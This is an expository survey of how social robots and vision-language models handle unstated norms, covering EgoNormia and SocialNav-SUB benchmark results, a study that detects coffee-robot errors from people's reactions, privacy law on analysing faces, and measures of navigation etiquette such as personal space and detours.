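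Some situations require none of this learning. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) programmed a delivery robot for apartment buildings with one courtesy. It drives down the middle of a hallway and, when it detects someone approaching eight metres away, moves to the left, the customary side in Japan. The team chose the distance in a pilot study with ten people. Changing lanes at six metres felt uncomfortably close, and some participants found ten metres confusing. The robot moves sideways slowly, so the person is about five metres nearer by the time it finishes.

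In the main experiment, 42 company employees walked through a mock-up of a hallway. They rated the robot that changed lanes early as safer and smoother than one that kept to one side at constant speed, one that slowed down at 1.2 metres and one that stopped at that distance. They also found it more polite than the first two, but not clearly more polite than the one that stopped. One participant said that seeing the robot recognise them and move aside gave "a sense of security". The lane change didn't get people to their destination any faster, and some would have preferred the robot to carry on normally while they gave way themselves. Residents with children, canes or shopping might judge it differently from employees.

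The robot ends up close to the wall, where SocialNav's social term would give it less reward than in the middle. Yet people liked the move because it showed them early that the robot had seen them and which way it would go. Shiba and colleagues could write this rule in advance because a straight, quiet hallway leaves little to interpret. At a blind corner, where the robot can't see anybody eight metres ahead, no way of moving was clearly better than the others. The team suggests trying adding lights or sounds there.

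## Judging from video what is appropriate: two tests of vision-language models

Fang and colleagues had a vision-language model choose the polite path for their robot. Two tests from 2025 measure how well these models make such judgements from video. In EgoNormia, the model judges what a person wearing a camera should do next, and in SocialNav-SUB it judges what is happening between a robot and the pedestrians around it.

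The newest scores come from *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which gave 543 of the EgoNormia questions to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025. The model chose the right action in 66.9 percent of them. Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on the whole of EgoNormia or on SocialNav-SUB. The original results come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how current models would do. Such scores go out of date quickly. An earlier version of *EgoNormia* reported a best result of 45 percent, and the later version reported 54.

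### A companion stuck in the mud

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions based on clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday video from wearable cameras. In one clip, the wearer is out hiking and a companion's boot is stuck in mud. The model gets five options for what the wearer should do next. One is to step into the mud and help free the boot, and another is to stay back, avoid unnecessary body contact and offer encouragement. The right answer is to go to dry ground first. The norm of helping a companion conflicts here with the norm of staying safe, and someone on firm ground can still help, while someone who steps in may get stuck too.

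The model has three tasks:

1. Choose the most appropriate action.
2. Choose the best reason for it from another list of five.
3. Mark every action that would be sensible, even if it isn't the best.

The score for the third task is the number of actions that both the model and the human validators marked, divided by the number that either marked. Suppose the validators mark going to dry ground and stepping in to help. A model that marks both, and also marks encouragement from a distance, scores two out of three, or 0.67.

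GPT-4o wrote most of the options. It took a description of the clip, changed it into three other situations and wrote the best action for each, so every wrong option would be right in another situation. In one question about a bag, the options are to unpack it onto a stall table, take out food for a meal, lift it and move forward in the line, or put it down and carry on a conversation. The fifth option is always "none". You can't choose without knowing which situation the wearer is in.

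That makes EgoNormia a good test of recognising what kind of scene this is. It is a weaker test of tact, because a robot in a queue has to know that it should move forward, but also how far to move and whether to wait for a woman who has stepped out to pick up her glove.

### Seeing the scene and judging it

| Who answered, and from what | Action and reason both right (%) | Action right (%) | Overlap on sensible actions (%) |
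|---|---|---|---|
| The same option every time | 25.3 | 25.3 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 17.7 | 19.9 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, question only | 22.1 | 28.3 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, written description of the scene | 41.5 | 45.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o, video | 39.8 | 45.1 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, video | 53.7 | 58.9 | 56.7 |
| People | 92.4 | 92.4 | 85.1 |

With video, the best model got both the action and the reason right in 53.7 percent of questions, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Without video, the same model did worse than always picking the same option. Rezaei and colleagues take this as proof that models can't rely on clues in the wording. But they had already removed questions whose answer was obvious without the clip, which partly guaranteed this result. On the third task, GPT-4o gained less than four points from seeing the scene.

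Rezaei and colleagues then read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions to find where it went wrong. More than 70 percent of the errors were in judging norms, and less than 25 percent were in perceiving the scene. Stronger models made a larger share of their errors in ranking two conflicting norms, and people made a larger share still.

Better cameras won't help much if that diagnosis is right, but there are reasons to doubt it. In *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), annotators who reviewed EgoNormia's answers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings next, but the annotators thought the person wearing the camera should finish the strip. A model that rejected raking would be marked wrong and seem to have misjudged a norm.

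The models also received only one frame per second and no sound, so they had very little of what people in the clips could see and hear. A glance between strangers can last less than half a second and fall between two frames, and a murmured "excuse me" is lost. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, that models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions and intent. A model may therefore name everything in the picture correctly and still fail to identify who is waiting for whom.

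GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 percent when it received five solved questions from similar scenes before each new one. Five random examples raised it only to 41.3 percent.

### Agreement with five strangers

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, the Texas recordings of considerately steered robots. For each 2.5-second scene, the model gets ten images in which the pedestrians are numbered, plus an overhead map of their positions. It answers 4,968 questions in total, such as whether person 3 is to the left of the robot, whether that person is coming closer, and whether the robot is avoiding, overtaking, following or yielding to them, or not considering them at all.

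At least five people answered each question, and they often disagreed. Munje and colleagues therefore score an answer by how many people gave the same one. In simplified notation, their two measures are:

Plain agreement = (1/N) Σ p(a)

Weighted agreement = (1/N) Σ p(a) / m

N is the number of questions, and the sum runs over all of them. For each question, p(a) is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, and m is the share who gave the most popular answer.

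If three of five people say A and two say B, a model that answers B scores 0.4 on plain agreement and 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, on the weighted measure. Answering A scores 0.6 and 1. If four people say A and one says B, answering B scores 0.2 and 0.25. The weighted measure gives a minority answer more credit when people are divided than when they mostly agree.

| Who answered | Plain agreement | Weighted agreement | Plain agreement, social questions only |
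|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Even the most popular answers score only 0.74 on plain agreement, so nobody can score 1. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but a set of simple rules did better.

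The rules use two lines, one from the robot to its goal and one along the pedestrian's path. If the lines cross, the pedestrian is in the way and the answer is that the robot is avoiding them. Otherwise, the answer is that the robot isn't considering them. The rules did best on the social questions even though they can never produce the answer that a robot is yielding or following.

The likely reason is that most people in a crowd don't affect what the robot does. When asked what the robot was doing with respect to a given person, o4-mini answered "not considering" 84 percent of the time. No participant had given that answer in 2.7 percent of those cases, compared with 57 percent of the cases where o4-mini answered "yielding to". A robot is considerate or rude mainly in the few moments when it has to yield, and those moments hardly affect the average. So the rules' high score is weak evidence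 that geometry is enough for good manners. Only two of the fifteen kinds of question are about what the robot should do, and the rest are about where people are or what is happening.

The models were weak at judging position. When Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the most common human answers about where people were and how they were moving, its agreement with humans on whether a pedestrian affected the robot rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Part of that gain is trivial, because someone in the robot's way will usually affect it, but the model's answers to the other social questions also improved.

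This seems to contradict EgoNormia, where perception caused few of the errors, but the two tests require different kinds of perception. Recognising a hike or a meal takes less precision than working out which of seven numbered pedestrians will cross the robot's path in the next second, and a robot in a station needs to do both.

### Coming up with the action

A robot facing a queue has no list of five options. It has to think of going round. For this reason, Li and colleagues built a successor to EgoNormia in which models see about five seconds of video, propose actions themselves and back each one with a visible fact and a reason. They score the result against human annotations of 190 clips:

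R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

Q_A measures how well the proposed actions match the annotated ones, Q_F does the same for the facts, and Q_S measures whether the right facts and reasons support each action. Because the overall score is the product of the three, a plausible action with a poor justification scores badly.

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the twelve models that Li and colleagues compared, with 0.385. Models usually did worst on the actions. They could describe the scene fairly well but missed many of the reasonable things to do in it.

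Reasonable answers can score poorly if the annotators happened not to list them, so 0.385 is not a failing grade. When three people each gave an action for 30 of the clips, their match with the annotated actions averaged 0.257. All twelve models scored higher than that on the full set when asked simply for a next action, but the conditions differed, so this doesn't show that models have better judgement than people.

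Jung and colleagues found a more specific weakness. They replaced the "none" option in their 543 questions with something that another person in the clip was doing. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 66.9 to 32.4 percent and picked the new option about half the time. An action from an unrelated clip lowered its score only to 62.6. (The 66.9 can't be set against the older scores in the table, because these questions seem to be easier: GPT-4o got 56.7 percent of them right, compared with 45.1 on the full set.)

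Copying someone else can be good manners, so some of those answers may have been acceptable. Jung and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 new questions in which copying is always wrong. In one, the viewer stands in the umpire's position behind home plate at a baseball game, and a model chose to get ready to hit the ball, as the batter was doing. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, answered 66.1 percent of the questions correctly. The only person tested answered 200 of them and got 94.5 percent right. GPT-5.4 was right 94.3 percent of the time when the proper response was to watch or listen, but only 50.9 percent of the time when the proper response was to act.

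This matters in a queue, where a robot that sees a customer step up to the counter must recognise that its own turn hasn't come. Training seems to help. Practice on similar questions raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5, from 29.0 to 75.2 percent. After training, however, it more often made the mistake of choosing actions that suited the occasion but were impossible from its position.

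### Knowing a norm and acting on it

The people who checked EgoNormia took a median of 76 seconds over each item, while the passengers who met the airport robot had only a second or two. Munje and colleagues consider reasoning models such as o4-mini too slow to run on a moving robot, although developers might use them to train faster models.

Even without time pressure, a model can describe a scene well and still make a poor decision. Munje and colleagues asked models to choose the robot's next position from several marked on the image, and compared the choice with what the human operator had done. The model o4-mini matched the operator 36 percent of the time. This rose to 39 percent when it first answered questions about the scene, and to 46 percent when it received the most popular human answers instead. Even then, more than half its choices differed from the operator's, though some of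 those may have been just as considerate.

*Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026) reports a similar gap in small models. Training on examples improved what the models wrote about a scene much more than their choice of action. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On 60 test images, GPT-4o chose the right action in 50 percent with a basic prompt and in 63 percent when told to explain its reasoning and compete against humans. A robot's conduct shouldn't depend on such wording, though the difference is only eight images and may be partly luck.

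Robots must also complete tasks, and the quickest way to do so may be rude. *NormAct* (2026) tests this situation and finds that models planning a task struggle to infer and follow unstated norms. They did much better when a separate component supplied cues about the context. In *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025), GPT-5 steered a simulated robot to its goal in 60 percent of runs when prompted directly, and in all runs with the help of a world model built on logical rules. Both results favour giving the model explicit support over relying on the model alone.

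Scores also vary widely with the test. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o reached 92.5 percent on images that illustrate five norms, more than twice its EgoNormia score. In *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots*, Galatolo, Cumbal and colleagues (2026) used pictures of people at a robot's information desk and asked, among other things, whether somebody was waiting for a turn or coming to interrupt. With four options, two small models scored 34 and 21 percent, when guessing would give 25. A single frame may not contain the answer, since someone who is waiting and someone about to interrupt can stand in the same spot. But a robot at a desk has to tell them apart, and models of this size are the most likely to run on the robot's own hardware.

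### Whose judgement counts

All 90 of EgoNormia's annotators lived in the United States, but Ego4D's 931 camera wearers filmed in 74 locations around the world, so people living in the United States decided what was appropriate in kitchens and markets elsewhere. The 153 people who answered for SocialNav-SUB were also in the United States, and its scenes come from one university campus. *NormViz* (2026) clearly improves on this. It covers norms from 16 countries, with annotators from each country checking the images, and a model has to judge a pair of contrasting pictures for a named country. A country is still a coarse unit, though, because a panel of sighted, able-bodied residents may not notice that a robot has stopped on the only ramp.

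People within one country disagree too, and the tests deal with this differently. Rezaei and colleagues required two validators to agree on the best action, and settled or discarded the disputed questions themselves. This process removed about half the candidate questions. The selection partly explains the human score of 92.4 percent, and people probably agree much less about everyday situations in general. Discarding disputed questions makes the answer key clearer, but it also removes the cases in which a robot most needs guidance.

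Munje and colleagues kept the disagreement, which is more honest, but not all of it concerns norms. The most popular answer about where a pedestrian was at the start won only 64 percent of the votes on average, compared with 82 percent for whether that pedestrian affected the robot. Participants probably disagreed about position because "ahead of" and "to the left of" were both fair descriptions, or because some of them were careless.

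Even when the disagreement is real, the most popular answer may be a poor guide to conduct. Suppose three of five people say a robot should pass between two friends who are standing apart, and two say it should go round. If the two who disagree think passing between the friends is rude, and nobody minds a detour, the robot should go round despite the majority's preference. A robot maker should therefore ask which actions people would object to, as well as which one they prefer.

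Some evidence suggests that people agree more easily on which actions are reasonable than on which one is best. When two annotators worked independently on 20 of Li and colleagues' clips, their agreement was 0.81 on the list of reasonable actions and 0.61 on the one to choose. EgoNormia shows the opposite pattern, with people scoring 85.1 percent on sensible actions and 92.4 percent on the best one, but only after disputes over the best one had been eliminated.

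None of these annotators was in the scene. Those who judged the robot in Texas had to guess from 2.5 seconds of video whether it had been rude, which a pedestrian who had to step aside for it knew firsthand.

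## Detecting violations from people's reactions: a coffee robot in a hallway

A pedestrian who has to step aside for a robot may frown, laugh or turn to a friend. If the robot could read such reactions, it would not need a list of rules. Like Garfinkel's students, it breaks unstated expectations, and it could in principle learn them by watching the people it meets.

*Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot error as a mismatch between what a person expects and what the robot does. By that definition, cutting into a queue is as much an error as dropping a cup. But nearly all the evidence is about failures like dropped cups.

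### Three weeks of coffee

Stiber and colleagues put a robot arm and a capsule coffee machine on a table in the hallway of a university building. Customers ordered on a touch screen. The arm then inserted a capsule, placed a cup, pressed the button and set the finished drink on a turntable. The system ran for six hours a day over about three weeks, and the team came by only to restock it.

The team programmed four mistakes to occur at random, at most one per coffee. The robot might leave out the capsule or the cup, or fail to press the button or pick up the finished coffee. It then corrected the mistake so that people got the drink they had paid for. It also made unplanned mistakes, which it could not correct.

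The recordings cover 49 participants in 39 interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors in 25 of these interactions, and people visibly reacted to 42 of them. Most often they smiled, talked, leaned in for a better look or reached in to help.

That rate is impressive, but it comes from researchers who studied the recordings, marked each error and looked for what followed. Software in the hallway would have to do the reverse and infer an error from a reaction such as a smile. The participants were also customers, who had a reason to watch the robot. The analysis does not include bystanders who only walked past or people who approached the robot but ordered nothing.

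The first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became visible. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably pulled the average up, and a typical customer may have reacted much sooner. A delay of 18.8 seconds may still leave time to save a coffee, but a person passing a robot on a pavement would be gone by then.

Reactions became clearer once an error had consequences. In one interaction, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, made the motions of inserting it and brewed plain hot water. The customer said "Oh no" and later explained that nothing would brew without a capsule. The robot left 22 errors uncorrected at first, and people reacted again to 14 of them as they saw the results. A robot that waits will therefore often get better evidence of an error, but only after the drink is spoilt.

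Seven participants came back at least once. Five of them tended to stop filming the robot, and three paid it less attention, for example by walking off or looking at their phones. If this continued for months, people would react less often even if the robot made as many mistakes as before, and a company that counted reactions would think the robot had improved.

### Smiles with other causes

The table compares what people did after errors with what they did during the rest of their visit.

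| Signal | After errors (% of 43 errors) | At other times (% of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44 | 0 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Looking away | 23 | 56 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Freezing | 14 | 0 |
| Filming the robot | 7 | 44 |

The columns can't be compared directly, because an initial reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds and a visit lasted more than five minutes. Smiles were therefore more concentrated around errors than the percentages suggest. Even so, people smiled after about 26 errors, and in about 24 interactions they smiled at least once at something else. A robot that took every smile as a sign of error would be wrong at least about half the time.

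Grimaces, shocked looks and attempts to help are much better evidence, though each followed fewer than half of the errors. Whether people help also depends on the kind of error, because they can easily see that a coffee machine needs a cup but have no obvious way to help a robot that is staring at them.

The other causes included phones, companions, people passing by and the robot's successes. Three of the returning customers reacted when the robot got something right that it had got wrong before, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time". Software that detects surprise could mark these successes as errors. Some participants also mistook intended behaviour, such as the robot's tight grip on the cups, for an error. A designer interested in tacit rules would want to find those reactions, even though an engineer might count them as false alarms, because they show where people's expectations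 differ from the designer's.

Groups gave the robot more useful information than people on their own, but also more irrelevant speech. They said something informative about 22 of their 23 errors, compared with 3 of 20 for people on their own. Like the bystanders who explained the dancing robot in Paris, people in groups had somebody to explain things to. But they also said about four irrelevant sentences a minute, while people on their own said one every ten minutes. Across all visits, only about half of the 732 sentences concerned the robot or its task.

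### What the laboratory systems could detect

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had already built a system that used people's reactions to detect errors while a robot was working. Cameras tracked small facial movements known as action units, and a language model interpreted what people said. If more than half of a four-second stretch looked like a facial reaction to an error, the system checked whether the robot was moving or had moved in the past three seconds. If so, it paused the robot and had it ask a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"

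Fourteen people worked with this system, and fourteen others with one that waited for them to report errors. In an assembly task, both systems caught every error that participants noticed, but the first took 9.0 seconds on average and the second 11.2. In a packing task, the first system again caught every error, and the second caught 91.7 percent.

People could also report errors to the first system, so the perfect scores don't show that reactions revealed every error. Reactions accounted for 38.5 percent of its detections in assembly and 53.8 percent in packing. The packing result is more encouraging because the face model had not been trained on that task or those people. Stiber and colleagues don't report how often the robot asked its question when nothing was wrong.

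The check on movement would cause trouble in a public place, though it makes sense for an arm that can do little harm while idle. The airport robot was most in the way when it had stopped in front of the toilet door, and this system would have ignored every frown once the robot had been still for three seconds.

In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointed up at the chin and cheeks. They watched 30 short videos. Ten showed a robot failing, ten showed a person failing, and in ten nothing went wrong. One model reconstructed the wearer's expression and head position, and another used these to detect whether the wearer was reacting to a failure. The team had usable data from 25 of the 30 participants and excluded the others for reasons that included large earrings shaking in front of the cameras.

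The model was right 65.8 percent of the time on people who were not in its training data. A model that used facial features from an ordinary camera in front of the participants reached 60.6 percent. About 58 percent of the frames showed people in the neutral state, so a model that always predicted "no failure" would have been right nearly as often as the second model.

After training on 5 percent of a person's own data, the neck-camera model reached 84.7 percent for that person. This may overstate how well it would recognise the same person's next reaction, because the team picked the training data at random and moments from a single reaction could end up in both the training and test sets. A passer-by can't supply personal training data, so the method is better suited to colleagues who work with the same robot every day.

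Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, using webcam recordings of people watching videos of failures at home or elsewhere. Lighting and camera angles varied, and the nine people in the test set did not appear in training. The organisers' own model scored 0.504 in balanced accuracy, against 0.5 for guessing, but three teams beat the organisers' models in at least one part of the challenge. Some clips labelled as failures may contain no reaction, because the labels record whether the video showed a failure, not whether the viewer reacted.

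A second set of recordings showed 29 people just before the outcome of an action, while they decided whether it would end well. A robot would benefit most from reading faces at this stage, because it could still stop. The organisers' model inferred people's predictions from their faces with an AUC of 0.564, only slightly better than guessing.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose that errors fill 2 percent of moments, and that people react in 80 percent of those moments and in 10 percent of all others. Out of 1,000 moments, 20 contain an error, and people react in 16 of them. They also react in 98 of the 980 moments without an error. The share of alarms that are real is

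P(error | reaction) = 16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 0.14.

The 2 percent is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In the coffee study, initial reactions to errors took up about 3 percent of the recorded time, and some of the robot's errors were deliberate.

| Moments with an error (%) | Reaction to an error (%) | Reaction at other moments (%) | Real alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 17 |
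| 2 | 80 | 1 | 62 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 87 | 80 | 10 | 98 |

Cutting out most of the unrelated reactions would help a great deal, whereas catching every error would barely help. The last row uses the mix of clips in the webcam test, where 87 percent showed a failure. With that mix, 98 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a high share of correct alarms on such a test is very weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a hallway.

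Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a reaction that several people share. If two people reacted independently, both would react in 64 percent of errors and 1 percent of other moments, and 57 percent of the alarms would be real. But people in a group don't react independently. Stiber and colleagues describe one person's response setting off the others', and a joke can start that chain as easily as a dropped capsule can.

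How the robot should respond to an alarm depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Asking the user works in a laboratory, where participants welcomed the questions and one said they made the robot feel like a teammate. With the assumed figures, the robot would ask 114 questions to find 16 errors. On a pavement, it would have to stop a stranger to ask each question, which would be more intrusive than many of the errors.

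The same alarms seem much more useful for reviewing recordings afterwards than for making the robot respond on the spot. A reviewer would need to look at 114 moments instead of 1,000 and would still find 16 of the 20 errors, perhaps including offences that nobody had thought to list.

### From a dropped cup to a cut queue

When a robot drops a cup, the mistake is obvious and funny, and nobody needs to be tactful about it. People may respond quite differently to bad manners. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) compared technical failures with violations of social norms in 201 videos of people dealing with a robot bartender, an assembly robot, a robot that asked for directions and a robot that people taught by moving its arms. They found 151 technical failures and 427 norm violations, such as asking again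 for directions the robot had already acknowledged or not looking at the person it was talking to.

People laughed less at norm violations than at technical failures, averaging 0.10 laughs per incident compared with 0.33. They also smiled less (0.46 compared with 0.69) and looked at the experimenter less often. They said more to the robot about the task and repeated themselves more, so they seem to have treated the violation as a misunderstanding to clear up. A detector trained on laughter at technical failures would miss many norm violations.

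The comparison is limited because most of the robots were in conversation with people who had agreed to take part. Repeating an order was a natural response for them, but someone whom a robot stares at on a platform has nothing to repeat. People also laughed much more in groups and when they could see an experimenter, though the experimenter was out of sight mainly in the assembly study, where people worked alone and concentrated on a task. If company does make people more expressive, a robot will get the least feedback from someone alone in a corridor.

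Queues provide a more direct test, at least with human offenders. Milgram's team cut into 129 queues in New York. According to The Grocer, a trade magazine, the intruders said they would like to get in, then faced forward. Only half met any negative reaction, and people in the queue ejected just one in ten. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, adds that people were far more likely to react to an intruder directly in front of them than to one several places ahead. A queue-cutting robot therefore most needs to see the face of the person directly behind it, whom a forward-facing camera would miss.

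Many other reactions hardly involve the face. Some pedestrians, for example, reacted to delivery robots by politely moving over. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, list silence among the signs that a spoken exchange has gone wrong. A robot can use that sign after asking a question, when people would normally answer. On a pavement, people aren't expected to speak to it, so their silence may mean that all is well or that they are keeping their annoyance to themselves.

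In the nearest experiment on movement, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues' *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023), 60 people followed a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. At times the robot spun on the spot or led them the wrong way, and they rated its competence on a five-point scale. Other people tried to guess the ratings. Those who saw only an animation of the follower's face were right 19 percent of the time, no better than chance, while those who saw a map of everyone's movements were right 40 percent of the time. The most accurate model was right 33 percent of the time using faces and 52 percent using the map, and adding faces to the map did not make it more accurate.

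If only a fifth of breaches of etiquette produced a visible reaction, and everything else stayed as assumed, about 4 percent of alarms would be real. Nobody has measured the actual share, and some offences would produce visible reactions more often. The passengers in the airport queue, for example, all stared at the robot that drove towards them. But people who dislike making a fuss would rarely trigger the detector, and a robot that learned from its alarms could end up imposing on them most. It might also misread the grimace of a person with Tourette syndrome, or the face of someone with Parkinson's disease, which can make people less expressive.

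### Reading strangers' faces

To find out whether it has offended someone, a robot of this kind has to study their face closely, which breaks the norm of civil inattention between strangers.

Getting proper consent in the coffee study took a lot of arrangement. The team taped off the area where the cameras recorded and put up signs beside it and on the doors to the hallway. Customers consented on the touch screen before ordering, and the camera that detected their arrival stored no video. A delivery robot moves along the street, so the area it records can't be taped off, and a pedestrian who objects would have to cross the road.

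Research also creates pressure to keep recognisable faces. Earlier rounds of the ERR@HRI challenge gave teams only extracted measurements, but Parreira and colleagues released the raw video so that models could learn from everything in it. Teams had to sign an agreement not to share the video. The neckband intrudes less on bystanders because it records only the person who has chosen to wear it.

In the European Union, a recording of a recognisable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so the operator needs a lawful ground for making it and must inform the people recorded. The EU's AI Act also regulates software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial movements. The Act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, whoever uses such software must tell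 the people exposed to it.

A copy of the coffee robot that inferred students' emotions in a European university hallway would therefore probably be illegal. In an airport, the operator might be allowed to analyse passengers' faces if it told them, but the ban would still protect the cleaners and café staff in the same pictures.

The Act's recitals exempt software that detects an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, and does not use it to infer an emotion. A manufacturer could argue that its robot links grimaces to dropped cups without inferring that anybody is upset. The argument is much weaker for breaches of etiquette, because the robot is meant to detect whether somebody minded.

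The United States has no general federal privacy law. Illinois, where delivery robots operate in Chicago, requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. It is less clear whether this requirement covers measurements of expression that can't identify anyone. If it does, complying would be impractical, because a robot could hardly get written consent from everyone it passes.

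A company could reduce the intrusion by having the robot analyse faces onboard, delete the images at once and keep only the time and place of each alarm. But with about six false alarms for every real one, somebody would need the images to tell which alarms were real. Recording where people step would partly avoid this conflict, because a laser scanner can measure a sidestep without capturing a face.

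## Measuring violations from movement, gaze and timing

A robot that steers around people has to track them, so it already records much of the data needed to judge its conduct. The tracks show where everyone was several times a second, without surveys or images of faces. Video and audio recordings add gaze and speech. Engineers use such records to compare navigation software, and a company or city could use them to count a fleet's violations.

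### What software can compute

In the table, d(t) is the distance between the robot and a person at time t, and v(t) is the robot's speed.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | min d(t) | Tracks |
| Time inside personal space | Total time during which d(t) < 1.2 metres | Tracks and a chosen limit |
| Detour | L − L₀: length of the person's path minus its length without the robot | Tracks and an estimate of L₀ |
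| Delay | T − T₀: duration of the person's walk minus its duration without the robot | Tracks and an estimate of T₀ |
| Sudden stop | max(−dv/dt): the robot's fastest loss of speed | The robot's log |
| Passages through a group | Number of times the robot's path crosses a line between two members | Tracks and knowledge of who is together |
| Length of stare | Longest unbroken time the robot's head points within, say, 10 degrees of a person's face | The robot's log and the person's position |
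| Gap or overlap in talk | Start of the reply minus end of the previous turn; a negative result is an overlap | Sound |

Detour and delay are hard to measure because L₀ and T₀ describe a walk that never took place. Before their hallway experiment in Japan, Shiba and colleagues measured each participant's ordinary walking speed. In a station, software would have to estimate L₀ and T₀ from other people's walks past the same spot when no robot was there. A single average would not be enough, because each situation has its own "standard pace", as John Lee and Rod Watson observed in work cited by Brown and colleagues. If the baseline came from commuters, a robot would seem to have delayed anyone strolling past the shops.

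It also matters whose movement the software measures. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) calculates path irregularity, the amount of unnecessary turning per metre, for the person as well as the robot. This measure is good at detecting accommodation work, since a bystander who weaves around a robot gets a high score. But the study also averages how quickly the person and the robot reach their goals into one "team" figure, so a robot that gained time by making people wait could leave that average unchanged.

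### One encounter in numbers

Suppose a traveller pulling a suitcase walks along a corridor at one metre per second. A robot comes towards her, slightly to one side, and stops. She waits one second, then walks around it. The positions are in metres.

| Time (seconds) | Traveller | Robot | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (5.8, −0.4) | 5.81 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4.8, −0.4) | 3.82 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (3.8, −0.4) | 1.84 |
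| 3 | (2, 0) | (3.8, −0.4) | 1.84 |
| 4 | (2.8, 0.6) | (3.8, −0.4) | 1.41 |
| 5 | (3.8, 0.6) | (3.8, −0.4) | 1.00 |
| 6 | (4.8, 0.6) | (3.8, −0.4) | 1.41 |
| 7 | (5.6, 0) | (3.8, −0.4) | 1.84 |

She is closest to the robot at five seconds, when she is 1.0 metre away. She is within 1.2 metres of it from √(1.2² − 1.0²) = 0.66 metres before that point to 0.66 metres after it, and she covers this 1.33-metre stretch in 1.3 seconds. She walks 6.0 metres instead of 5.6 in a straight line, a detour of 0.4 metres. Without the robot she would have needed 5.6 seconds, so her delay is 1.4 seconds.

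Suppose four people are queuing at a café, standing 0, 0.8, 3.8 and 4.6 metres from the counter. The third customer has left a gap to keep a doorway clear. A robot drives into the gap from the side at half a metre per second, stops in the middle and faces the counter. It has taken third place in the queue, and none of the customers has moved.

| Measure | Robot in the corridor | Robot in the queue |
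|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 1.0 metre | 1.5 metres |
| Time inside personal space | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Detour | 0.4 metres | 0 |
| Delay | 1.4 seconds | 0 |

The robot that pushed in does better on all four measures than the corridor robot that stopped for a traveller, so it would meet any limits that robot met. Measuring delay would reveal the offence only if the software followed each customer to the counter and calculated when their turn should have come, which requires recognising the queue and its order first. Counting passages through a group would also reveal it if the software identified the four as a group, but the count would then include robots that crossed a long queue at a sensible place, as people do.

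### A common list of measures

Robotics researchers have tried to agree on what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight principles from discussions around a 2022 symposium. A robot should be safe, comfortable to be near, polite and legible, meaning that others can tell where it is going. It should also follow social norms, understand others, take the initiative to resolve conflicts, and suit its behaviour to the context. Context determines how much weight the other principles get. For example, a hospital robot rushing a drug to a doctor may be less polite than one delivering mail.

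The guidelines for measurement sensibly advise researchers to weed out bad software in simulation, then use validated surveys once the robot is reliable. Researchers should also state the limits they chose and show how results are distributed, because an average can hide a few bad encounters. The choice of limit can determine whether a violation is recorded at all. The robot in the corridor spent 1.3 seconds inside the traveller's personal space under Hall's limit of 1.2 metres, but never entered it under the 0.5 metres that Francis and colleagues give for "personal space compliance".

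The paper also recommends 19 computed measures, including collisions, travel time, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), smallest distance to a person and time to collision. None covers gaze, talk, or passing through a group. A robot that signals with lights or sounds gets no credit for it, which Francis and colleagues acknowledge is unfair.

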